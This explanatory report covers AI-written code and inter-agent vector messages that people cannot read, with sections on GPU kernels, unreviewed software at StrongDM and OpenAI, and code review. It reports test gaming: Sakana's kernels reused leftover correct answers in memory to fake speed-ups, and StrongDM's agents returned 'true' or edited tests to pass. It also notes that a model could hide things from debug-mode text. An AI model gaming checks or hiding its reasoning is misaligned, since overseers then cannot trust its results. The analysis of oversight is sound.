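| Cache-to-Cache, which translates between different models | 23% | 21% |

LatentMAS can clearly transmit facts, but Cache-to-Cache showed no clear sign of doing so in Cheng and colleagues' tests. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) reports better accuracy and efficiency than exchanging text. Cheng and colleagues tested only one released version of each system and don't claim that those reported gains are false. The receiver also got almost every question right when the facts were in its prompt as text. This shows that plain text was sufficient for the task, though it wasn't a full test of text messages between agents.

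Results may differ on harder problems. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) ran a similar test with advanced mathematics problems. LatentMAS-style messages raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3 model by 15 points. Messages about other problems raised it by 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 points depended on the messages being about the right problem. For a larger model, most of the gain remained when the messages were about other problems. These figures are rough because the samples were small, in some cases only 60 or 100 questions.

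Developers who want better accuracy should therefore run this kind of swap test before they give up readable messages. The case for giving them up is stronger when the goal is speed.

### What people can inspect in a vector message

A reviewer can read the question, each agent's instructions and the final answer, but can't tell from the vectors what one agent told another. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" meant to help, in which each agent also writes some text from the same starting point as its vectors. The text is only for people to read, and the next agent still receives the vectors.

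Zou and colleagues checked this text by hand for 100 school mathematics problems. The text was correct for 77 of the 80 problems with a right final answer, and contained an error for 18 of the 20 with a wrong one. An error in the text is therefore a useful sign that the answer may be wrong, but this doesn't show that the text is a translation of the vectors, because the same model is likely to make mistakes on the same problems whether it writes words or not.

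One of their examples shows why this matters. In a puzzle about toy prices, one sentence says that a doll costs the same as three action figures and that a red car costs $4. The refiner merged these facts and wrote that the doll costs as much as three figures plus a car. The solver made the same mistake and gave the total as $54 instead of $50. It may have picked up the mistake from the refiner, but it also read the puzzle and could have misread the sentence independently, and the text can't show which happened.

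Debug mode also gives up some of the savings, because every agent has to write text again. And a model that was hiding something would not have to reveal it in text that has no effect on the result.

Vector messages also make a system harder to change, because the agents must use the same model or compatible ones unless someone trains a translator between them. With Agora, by contrast, an agent that loses its weather service can reuse the same protocol document with another service that uses a different model.

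Liu recommends vectors for intermediate messages between closely linked agents when speed is critical, and ordinary language where people need to oversee the work or different organisations are involved. These cases may be hard to keep apart, because an intermediate message that nobody expects to read can become the most important evidence after something goes wrong.

### What software can restore

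The saving from a compact format costs human readers little if a fixed rule can reverse it.

| What is removed | Can software restore it? |
|---|---|
| Indentation, spaces and line breaks | Yes, in a standard style |
| Python's keywords and punctuation, in SimPy | Yes, by fixed rules |
| Field names in a message | Yes, with the schema |
| Names in a program | Only with a list of the originals |
| Comments and reasons for a design | Only from a saved copy |
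| Words between agents that exchange vectors | No, because the agents never wrote any |

For the first four rows, models can use the compact form while people read the full one, as long as the team keeps the converter, the schema and the list of names. All three then become part of the trusted base, because a faulty converter could show reviewers a different program from the one that runs.

A model can write new comments for old code, but it has to infer why the code was written that way, and a plausible wrong reason could mislead the next person who changes the program. Saving the vectors that agents exchange would let investigators rerun a decision and swap messages to find which ones caused a bad answer, but they still couldn't read the messages.

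## GPU kernels and the comparison with compilers

Speed is also the main reason for giving up readable kernels. A kernel is a small, optimised program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), on a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip. Running a language model means running the same few kernels over and over, so even a small speed-up can save a lot of computing time. Engineers have long accepted kernels that only specialists can follow, and AI systems now write some that even specialists may be unable to explain.

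### Why fast kernels are hard to read

A readable program for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, A and B, needs only four lines:

```python
for i in range(n):
    for j in range(n):
        for k in range(n):
            C[i][j] += A[i][k] * B[k][j]
```

A simple kernel for multiplying two n × n matrices fetches about 2n³ numbers from memory. This is slow because GPUs do arithmetic much faster than they fetch data. A faster kernel copies square blocks of each matrix, called tiles, into a small, fast memory near the arithmetic circuits and uses each number many times before discarding it. With tiles t numbers wide, the kernel fetches only about 2n³/t numbers from main memory, so tiles 128 numbers wide reduce the fetches by a factor of 128.

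This takes a lot of extra code. The programmer has to decide when to load each tile, how to divide the work among thousands of threads, and where threads must wait for each other. The best choices differ from chip to chip, and none of them is part of the calculation itself.

Some optimizations make it harder to see what a kernel is calculating. In *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote kernels in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's GPUs. To add up each row of a matrix, the model multiplied the matrix by a column of ones. This gives the same answer, since 3 + 5 + 2 equals 3×1 + 5×1 + 2×1, but it uses the chip's special circuits for matrix multiplication. On one GPU, it was 12.5% faster than the ordinary version.

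To find the largest of several floating-point numbers, the model could rearrange their bits so that they sorted in the same order when read as integers, then compare them as integers. Someone who didn't know the trick would wonder why the kernel was comparing integers.

### A kernel that OpenAI's engineers couldn't explain

In 2026, OpenAI invited analysts from the research firm SemiAnalysis to test Jalapeño, a chip it had designed for running language models. One of the analysts, Jordan Nanos, told Mansour Karam of *Fireside Alpha* in an interview about looking at a model-written kernel with OpenAI's engineers. *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the interview and calls the program a GPU kernel, though it was probably for Jalapeño.

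Nanos said that the engineers knew a lot about the hardware and the concepts, but had "no idea" what this kernel for the DeepSeek model did: "You can go line by line and it's like nope, nope, nope." The AI had tested the kernel, which gave correct results and ran fast. Nanos concluded that people don't necessarily have to reason deeply about such code.

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that OpenAI had no kernel for DeepSeek's type of attention, the step in which a language model relates words to each other, until SemiAnalysis's benchmark required one. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then wrote it without help from the company's kernel engineers. Jalapeño's kernels resemble assembly code, which lists a chip's instructions almost one by one, and some are about 3,000 lines long.

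OpenAI runs correctness checks on these kernels. The analysts also confirmed that models scored about the same on a school mathematics test whether they ran on Jalapeño or on Nvidia's chips. This test would reveal a badly broken kernel, but perhaps not one that failed only on rare inputs.

The story is one visitor's account of engineers scrolling through code during a demonstration. The engineers might have understood the kernel after a day's study, and someone else at OpenAI may already have understood it. Tangermann also reports that Jeremy Nixon told *Business Insider* that some engineers can no longer make sense of AI-written code. Nixon founded Infinity, which makes software for optimising chips, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

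### Model-written kernels in use

There is better evidence that these kernels are fast. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts on selected parts of one model. As of August, the company planned to start using the Jalapeño chip by the end of the year.

Anthropic has made a similar claim about moving its software to AMD's chips. Downing's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (2026) reports that Claude wrote almost all the kernels for one model's prompt processing in about three days, while such a move had previously taken up to 12 months. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) says that the figure comes from a presentation to investors before Anthropic's stock-market listing, and that the software reached a usable speed.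 Both companies had reasons to present their results favorably, and neither figure measures how often a generated kernel gives wrong answers.

Google has published more about its checks. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, the agent that found Borg's scheduling rule, on two kernel problems. The first was to choose tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rule than with the experts' rule. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, and Google put the new rule into production. A poor tile size could slow the kernel down but couldn't change its answer, because the rule didn't change the mathematics.

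The second problem, which involved editing compiler-generated code, was riskier. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a chip, often through several intermediate versions. Google's XLA compiler had already produced heavily optimised intermediate code for the attention kernel of a model that runs on GPUs at large scale. Engineers normally look at this code only when debugging. AlphaEvolve edited it directly, making the kernel 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster.

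These edits could have changed the code's output, so the researchers compared every proposed version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues don't describe how the experts did this or how long it took, but the experts only had to study the final version and could compare it with code that already worked.

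*The Kernel I Wrote Without Knowing CUDA* is an essay by someone who had worked in technology for 25 years but had never written a GPU kernel. They submitted one, presumably with an AI's help, to a library that several AI systems use. The kernel passed all six of its correctness tests, but a maintainer with a question about the code could not expect the submitter to know the answer.

### How Sakana's kernels exploited their test

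Automatic tests can be very unreliable when a search is rewarded for passing them. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Sakana reported that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a widely used AI library.

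Programmers outside the company ran the published kernels and soon found that one with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was really about three times slower than PyTorch. It had exploited the way the test program used memory:

1. The test program ran the trusted version, which left a copy of the correct answer in a part of the GPU's memory that was free for reuse.
2. The new kernel received that part of memory for its own answer.
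3. The kernel skipped some of the calculation, so the old numbers stayed in place and the test program accepted them.

The new kernel failed when one programmer ran it before the trusted version instead of after it. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pasted the code into one of the company's smaller models, which found the bug in 11 seconds. Beyer also noted that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got very different results. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, strengthened the test program and said it would revise its results.

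Readable source code helped here, because outsiders could inspect it and a model could find the bug in it. But some of the warning signs would have been just as clear if the kernel had been unreadable. The claimed speed-up was implausibly large, and the result depended on which version ran first.

### What it costs to prove a kernel correct

A proof can cover inputs that tests miss. Costa and colleagues measured how much speed GPT-6 Astra's kernels lost when they also had to pass a proof checker. The model translated the kernels into PTX from Triton, a language that hides most details of the chip. Triton's compiler normally does this translation.

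The model had to follow a fixed contract that specified the data size, the form of the inputs, the number of threads and the type of GPU. Any PTX program was acceptable if it ran safely and matched the Triton kernel's results, apart from small rounding differences. The model wrote a version, received test results and timings, and tried again.

The tests used inputs chosen to provoke numerical errors, and the researchers tuned the Triton kernels first so that the model's kernels wouldn't be compared with slow code. Across 22 kernels, the model's versions ran at between 0.83 and 3.34 times the speed of Triton's. When a kernel's name and code matched one function but its comments specified another, the model translated what the code did.

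Costa and colleagues then added Volta, a program that tries to prove that a PTX kernel does the same calculation as the original. If a kernel used an instruction that Volta didn't support, the model had to rewrite it. The table shows speeds relative to Triton's compiler:

| Operation | Tests only | Tests and proof |
|---|---|---|
| Setting negative numbers to zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix times a list of numbers | 1.15 | 1.15 |
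| Attention | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Image filtering (convolution) | 1.35 | 0.77 |
| Matrix times matrix | 1.03 | 0.24 |

Requiring a proof removed all of the model's advantage on the last three operations. This loss came from making the kernels checkable rather than readable, since the proved kernels did not have to be easier for people to follow.

Most of the loss seems to come from the checker's limits. The researchers extended Volta to cover many of the newer instructions, and it could then verify the model's unrestricted kernels for 10 of 12 common operations and 6 of 10 from recent research. But the trusted base grew from 42,000 to 60,000 lines of code, and a mistake in any of the new rules could make Volta accept a faulty kernel. Volta also treats decimal numbers as exact, so only the tests cover rounding errors.

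### The case for giving up readable code

Some researchers expect far more software to become as hard to read as these kernels. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), the computer scientist Nir Shavit argues that models write readable code today only because they learned from people. Chess and Go programs first imitated human games, then trained against themselves and found moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects that models trained to optimise code will likewise find constructs that "work well and read terribly".

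Programs would then become what Shavit calls "algorithmic objects". People could test their behaviour, much as physicists test nature, but might learn little by reading their code. AI tools would establish whether the programs were correct, fast and safe. Shavit thinks this isn't so different from trusting a colleague's code because of their record. Since the AI that wrote a program could always analyse or change it later, nobody would need to spend effort on comments or readability.

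The comparison with chess works better for kernels than for most software. A chess game can be scored by who won, and a kernel by whether its output matches that of a trusted kernel, so a program can train against either score. A hospital's booking system has no comparable score. If a score leaves something out, more optimisation can make the result worse, as it did for Sakana.

Code that people can't read may also be harder for the AI that wrote it to change or repair, because models seem to work better with meaningful names and clear structure.

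Mark Seemann had published several objections to this kind of argument in March, in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*. The most important is about security. Tests might convince a team that a program does its job, but it is much harder to convince them that "a black box is secure", because an attacker will look for inputs that nobody thought to test. In C, a small memory error can let an attacker take over a program. Other languages make that error impossible, which is useful even if nobody reads the code.

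Seemann also points out that models don't give the same output every time, so if a model wrote separate machine code for each type of processor, the versions could behave differently.

Shavit could accept most of this, since a program can be full of automatic checks and still be unreadable. Shavit and Seemann disagree mainly over how to establish trust. Shavit would rely on AI tools and observed behaviour, while Seemann wants a language with rules that a compiler can enforce.

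### Why programmers can trust compilers

A reader's comment below Shavit's essay makes the usual comparison with compilers, which the essay itself doesn't mention. The commenter, who began writing assembly code around 1980, sees AI as "one more level of abstraction". Almost nobody reads compiler output, so by this comparison perhaps nobody will need to read a model's either.

Programmers can ignore a compiler's output for several reasons. The source language has a defined meaning, so if the output does something else, the compiler has a bug. The same compiler with the same settings normally gives the same output for the same source, so engineers can reproduce a fault and check the fix. Many people use the same compiler, so a bug that one user reports gets fixed for everyone. In aviation, regulators also want evidence about a code generator before its users can skip checking its output.

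Even so, compilers have bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested them with Csmith, a program that writes random, valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

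CompCert, which comes with a computer-checked proof that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning, did much better than the other compilers. Csmith found errors in it, but they came from parts that the proof didn't cover and from an incomplete description of the target processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The researchers then tested a version from early 2011 for about six years of processor time and didn't find it generating any wrong code. The other compilers had far more users, but those users hadn't found all the bugs that a proof would have ruled out.

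AI has since made this kind of testing much easier. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using AI models to build a similar tester for ptxas, Nvidia's compiler for PTX. In three days, the tester found 40 programs that ptxas translated wrongly. A week later the count was about 80, though some probably had the same cause. Lebar never read the tester's code, which was reasonable because anyone could run one of the 40 programs and see the wrong answer.

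Lebar also asked agents to read the source code of LLVM, a compiler that many languages share. The agents reported hundreds of plausible bugs. On average, these were less serious than the bugs the tester found, and some weren't bugs. But one was a rare fault that could silently corrupt data, and a random tester would have been very unlikely to find it. The agents could look for it only because LLVM's source code is public.

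### What a language model lacks

A model that writes software has few of the properties that make compilers trustworthy, although it depends on what people give it to work from:

| Property | Ordinary compiler | Model translating a Triton kernel | Model following a request in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source has a defined meaning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same source gives the same output | Normally | No | No |
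| Many users share and test the output or the tool that made it | Yes | The model, but usually not the kernel | The model, but usually not the program |

The most important difference between compilers and language models is how much their input specifies. Programmers who ignore a compiler's output still have the source code, which specifies everything the program must do. A request in English leaves most of those details for the model to fill in, and the generated code is the only complete record of them. If nobody reads that code, nobody may know what those details are. When a model translates a Triton kernel, however, people can still read the original.

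Costa and colleagues' results also show how much a model's output can vary. They had the model translate the same image-filtering kernel five times, and the translations ran between 1.71 and 2.23 times as fast as Triton's version. A team can save the best one and keep using it. But testing that kernel shows little about the next one the model writes, so the team has to check each new kernel from the beginning. Wide use of the model doesn't remove this need, because its users mostly run different programs and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

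Checking each output avoids having to trust the model. Volta does this, and so did the Google experts who confirmed the attention kernel. The check requires a trusted original for comparison, which usually exists for kernels but not for new applications. Other software must still be trusted, too. After Volta has proved a PTX kernel correct, Nvidia's software, normally ptxas, still has to translate it for the chip.

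## Software shipped without people reading the code

New applications, unlike most kernels, usually have no trusted original to compare them with, so developers have relied on people reading at least some of the code before release. In February 2026, two software teams described how they had largely stopped doing this. The AI team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can use a company's computer systems, forbids people to write or review code. An OpenAI team built an internal product whose code people could review but didn't have to.

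### Why ordinary tests failed at StrongDM

StrongDM's AI team started in July 2025 with three people. One of them, co-founder Justin McCarthy, calls their system a "software factory", in which people write specifications and agents write the code, run it and revise it until it works. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) traces the idea to late 2024, when a new version of Claude 3.5 could work on a program for a long time without its mistakes piling up.

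The team didn't get far until it added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. McCarthy's example is code that simply returns "true". In software that controls access to folders, it might look like this:

```python
def can_open(user, folder):
    return True

assert can_open("Ana", "payroll")     # Ana works in payroll
```

The function passes the test in the last line, but it also lets everyone else open the folder. A better set of tests would include someone who shouldn't have access. But agents that can see the tests can write code that handles only those cases, and agents that can edit the tests can change them to match the code.

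### Scenarios and satisfaction scores

StrongDM's AI team replaced many of its tests with scenarios, which describe something a user does from start to finish. For example, after Ana moves from payroll to sales and her manager asks for new permissions, she should be able to open the sales folder but not the payroll folder. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase so the agents writing the code can't see them. Willison (2026) compares this to hiring outside testers who try hard to break a product, in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*.

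Much of StrongDM's software contains language models, which may respond differently each time. A single pass or fail therefore means little, so the team looks at many runs and has a language model judge whether each would satisfy the user. The satisfaction score is the share of all runs that probably would. Here is an invented example:

| Scenario | Runs | Runs judged satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
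| A new employee gets access to a shared folder | 100 | 99 |
| A manager approves a request in Slack | 100 | 98 |
| An employee who leaves loses all access | 100 | 91 |

The score is 288 out of 300, or 96%, but the last scenario failed nine times, and some of those failures could let a former employee read company files. A team would need to look at each scenario separately and set a much higher standard for some. McCarthy gives no actual scores and no minimum for release.

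The judge can also be wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 runs are satisfactory, and the judge accepts all 90 plus half of the other 10. The score would be 95%, and more runs wouldn't correct it, because the judge would keep making the same mistake. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* warns that when similar models write and judge the code, both may overlook the same fault.

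Hidden scenarios can also lose their value if agents keep revising a program until its score is high enough, because the program may end up fitting those particular scenarios. The team would then need new ones, just as Google's engineers tested Borg's scheduling rule on workloads the search had not used.

### Simulated copies of Okta and Slack

StrongDM's product manages permissions in services that other companies run. Those services limit how many requests a customer can send, may charge for them, and may treat heavy testing as an attack. Some failures would also be dangerous to cause in a live system.

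The team therefore had agents build working copies of six services: Okta, which manages employees' logins, Jira, which tracks work, Slack, which carries workplace messages, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, explains roughly how this worked:

1. The team gave agents a service's public documentation, which describes how other programs can communicate with it.
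2. The agents wrote a program that responded in the same way.
3. The team aimed to make the copy fully compatible with the most popular client libraries, which are ready-made code that developers use to connect to the real service.
4. The agents could then add a simplified screen, so people could see what was happening.

Simulated employees use these copies to request access, and the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour. McCarthy says building such copies was always possible but used to cost too much for anyone to propose it.

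The scenarios, the judge and the copies are part of the trusted base. If the copy of Okta differs from the real service, StrongDM's software could pass every scenario and still fail for customers. The client libraries reduce this risk because other developers wrote them to work with the real service, but they may not show how that service behaves when it is overloaded or partly broken.

All this testing is expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens has room to improve. Willison works this out as $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

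### OpenAI's code for future agents

OpenAI's team began with an empty codebase in August 2025 and had Codex, the company's coding agent, write everything, including the tests and documentation. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that after five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. The team grew from three engineers to seven and had merged roughly 1,500 changes into the main version of the code. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand.

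Even at 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read a million lines once. The team instead had agents review almost every change. Codex could start its own copy of the product, click through it in a browser and read its logs. To fix a bug, it could record a video of the fault, change the code, and record another of the product working.

The team's standard was that code should be correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs". Lopopolo accepts that the result doesn't always match people's taste. Clear names and structure seem to help models as well as people, so this standard probably leaves most of the code readable. People could still read it in an emergency, which may not be true of a kernel like the one that puzzled OpenAI's engineers.

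An agent can't use a decision that exists only in a chat or an engineer's memory, so the team put design decisions, plans and known problems into files alongside the code. The team first tried one large instruction file, but the file left less room in the agent's context for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that tells agents where to find everything else. Automatic checks look for missing links and outdated pages, and another agent looks for documents that no longer match the code.

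The team sometimes avoided outside code for the same reason. Rather than use a public package for running several tasks at once, it had Codex write a small replacement that agents could inspect and test.

### Fixed layers, automatic rules and Friday cleanups

Agents copy the patterns in a codebase, including bad ones. At first, the OpenAI team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The team couldn't keep up, so it turned its preferences into rules that a computer could enforce.

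Under the main rule, the code for each part of the business, such as app settings, has six fixed layers: data types, configuration, data storage, services, the running program and the screens. Code may depend on other layers in one direction only. Features that every part needs, such as login, come in through one shared interface. Programs called linters check the code and reject any change that breaks these rules.

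Other linters check names, file sizes and the format of logs. Their error messages include instructions the agent can follow to fix the problem. The team also requires Codex to check the form of data where it enters the program, much as the clinic's schema would reject an appointment without a start time. Codex can choose how to write that check.

Background agents now look for code that breaks the team's principles and propose small repairs. People can review most of these in under a minute, and the system then merges them automatically. Lopopolo writes that teams usually postpone such strict structure until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early.

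### What people still read

Both teams apply the readability constraint to other material instead of the code. At StrongDM, people write and read specifications and scenarios. At OpenAI, they work with task descriptions, plans, design documents and rules about boundaries between parts of the program.

StrongDM has taken this to an extreme with Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of its factory. Willison found that its public release contained no code, only three documents describing the software in great detail and a note telling readers to give them to a coding agent of their choice.

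A specification is much shorter than the program, so more people can review and debate it. But like a request in English, it leaves some details to the agent, so two agents could follow Attractor's documents and produce programs that behave differently.

Boundaries also help engineers find faults, because knowing which layers can affect each other leaves fewer places to look. But a program can obey every rule about layers and still calculate a customer's bill wrongly. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, makes this criticism of OpenAI's account, which has much more about keeping the code tidy than about verifying what it does. The criticism is slightly harsh, because Codex did reproduce bugs and test its fixes in the running product, though Lopopolo doesn't report how often those checks missed something.

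### What the two teams left out

Neither McCarthy nor Lopopolo gives a defect rate or the result of a security audit. They also don't compare the team with a similar one that reviewed its code, so outsiders can't tell how giving up review affected the number of faults. Böckeler adds that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code.

The missing audit matters most for StrongDM because it builds security software, which Willison calls "the last thing you would expect" a team to build from unreviewed code. Users often notice a broken feature but may miss a flaw that lets someone else read their files.

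Both accounts also cover a short period, about seven months at StrongDM and five at OpenAI. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well the structure of such a codebase will hold up over years. Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, announced that the security company Delinea had completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March. The sale isn't evidence about the quality of the unreviewed code.

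A smaller team has published some figures. Two people run a software factory at Twill, the hiring marketplace that Cate (2026) describes in *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory*. The number of changes they merged rose from 31 in April 2026 to 931 in November. Cate (2026), in *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory*, also counts urgent repairs to the live product:

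| Month | Urgent repairs | Repairs that fixed defects |
|---|---|---|
| August (launch) | 8 | 7 |
| October | 4 | 2 |
| November | 4 | 1 |

One urgent defect in a month with 931 merged changes is a good result. The figure excludes defects that could wait for an ordinary release or that nobody had noticed, and there is again no comparison team. Outsiders can still assess it, and StrongDM and OpenAI could have published similar counts.

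Twill's checks also address the problem StrongDM had with tests. When an agent fixes a bug, it must undo the fix, show that a named test now fails, and then restore it. A test that passes whatever the code does would fail this check. The team relies on many of its other automatic rules only after confirming that they can fail. The checks cost more than the AI that writes the code.

### Who is liable for code that nobody read

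Suppose that StrongDM's software lets an intruder in because of a subtle mistake in a part that no person ever saw. Stanford Law School asks whether the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the AI model or the company that sold the product would be liable. Its analysis identifies three gaps:

- **Liability:** the law on product liability, professional licences and warranties developed on the assumption that someone had looked at the work.
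- **Disclosure:** a seller could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the code and tested it against simulated services, with a high satisfaction score. But no standard defines a sufficient score, and auditors have no method for assessing the answer.
- **Contracts:** sellers still use the broad disclaimers that they used when engineers reviewed the code.

The analysis suggests that a confident seller could offer a new kind of warranty, based on how many scenarios it tests or how accurate its simulated services are. Insurers cannot yet price that risk, and investors might see the warranty as an unnecessary liability, so sellers have little reason to be the first to offer one.

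Deciding who should pay may be easier than the analysis implies, since the company that sold the product is an obvious candidate. It may be harder to decide whether the company took reasonable care. A customer could argue that reading the code was a basic precaution, and the company could reply that testing with its scenarios exposed more faults than a reader would have found.

Stanford Law School says that StrongDM's design makes it difficult to trace a failure to a responsible person. But StrongDM has also released a system that stores agents' conversations and tool output in a form that nobody can alter later. Investigators could use such a record to find out which instructions led to faulty code and which scenarios the code had passed. The record wouldn't show that those scenarios were good enough, but whoever chose them could be held responsible for that choice.

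### Amazon's code-safety measures

People often cite Amazon's 2026 outages as an example of what happens when AI-written code gets too little review, but the evidence for this is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week in March, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. According to the *Financial Times*, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages.

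Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If this is right, the outages provide little evidence about unread code. But the one involving the tool shows that AI can contribute to a failure without writing code, and that OpenAI's team had good reason to look for outdated documents.

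Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of infrastructure for Amazon's shopping site, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important systems. Amazon introduced a 90-day "code safety reset", which Business Insider first reported, according to TelecomLive's *Amazon tightens reviews of AI-written code, imposes 90-day ‘code safety reset’*. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* lists its measures as two-person review, mandatory documentation of changes, and audits by executives across about 335 critical systems.

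Fortune (2026) also reported a plan to have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. The denial and the reports of the reset could both be true, because a rule that two people must review changes to critical systems applies whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Amazon hasn't slowed down everywhere. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes a team in its cloud business that took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. The company's revised guidance for engineers, introduced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), prioritizes the outcome over the choice of tools.

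### More code than reviewers can read

Even teams that want people to review everything are struggling to keep up. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites figures from Meta for the past year. The average change submitted by a person contained 106% more code, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, which suggests that each developer was adding about three times as much code. Reviewers looked at a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

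Addy Osmani, who helps build Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents write code much faster, and people's reading speed hasn't changed. Houck's earlier research also found that developers want to spend only about 7% of their time on review.

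Agents can take over some of the work of reviewing code. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) reports that an AI reviewer examines nearly every change at Anthropic, and that the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. Anthropic also looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and estimated that the AI reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. That is a useful improvement, since those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them.

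Code review serves purposes besides finding bugs. Osmani cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% were about defects. In the rest, developers suggested better approaches, taught each other and shared background knowledge. Laycock (2026) argues in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* that teams have been using review to solve the wrong problems. Once people stopped reading each other's code, a team would have to arrange other ways to share knowledge, such as discussing designs before the agents start.

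### How AI help affects developers' understanding

A team that stops reading code may still need someone to fix faults that its agents can't. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial of how AI help affects the skills that person would need. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once.

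Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, based on the older model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of about 15 percentage points, which Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Developers without AI ran into more errors and probably learned from having to fix them.

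The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. Still, the last row suggests that developers can let AI write the code and understand it afterwards if they make the effort.

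Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, notes that the quiz came immediately after the tasks and may not predict long-term skill. Nobody in the trial went months without reading code, as StrongDM's engineers might. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because people don't have to think about what to ask at each step. Balepur and colleagues found some support for this: students understood their own programs less well when an agent had edited them.

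The two experiments tested different kinds of knowledge. Engineers who know Trio well could forget how to use it without much harm if agents always handle it. It would be more serious if nobody on the team could find a fault that the agents missed. Stanford Law School warns that a team could lose this ability gradually while its software appeared to work, and discover the loss only during a serious failure.

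### Matching review to risk

*The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the head of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, thinks manual review could disappear altogether within two years. Osmani, who used to advise developers to read every line, now says people can stop reading most code, but that every change still needs some kind of review and a person who decides to release it and answers for that decision.

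Osmani thinks the right amount of review depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read, and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. A wrong colour on a web page is easy to see and fix, but deleted customer records may be impossible to recover. Twill follows much the same principle. Agents review all its changes, but a person must approve any change to the database and look at how many records it will affect.

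By this standard, StrongDM's rule against human review looks hard to justify for all of its code. If a fault exposes confidential files, the company can repair the software but can't undo the disclosure. The rule would be easier to defend if the company published strong evidence that its scenarios catch such faults, or if people read the small part of the code that ultimately grants or denies access.

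Osmani, who helps build a coding agent, admits to not being neutral. The team behind that agent has adopted a similar policy. Wang (2026), writing with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains that the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to reverse. Under its rule "You land it, you own it", whoever lands a change is responsible for it.

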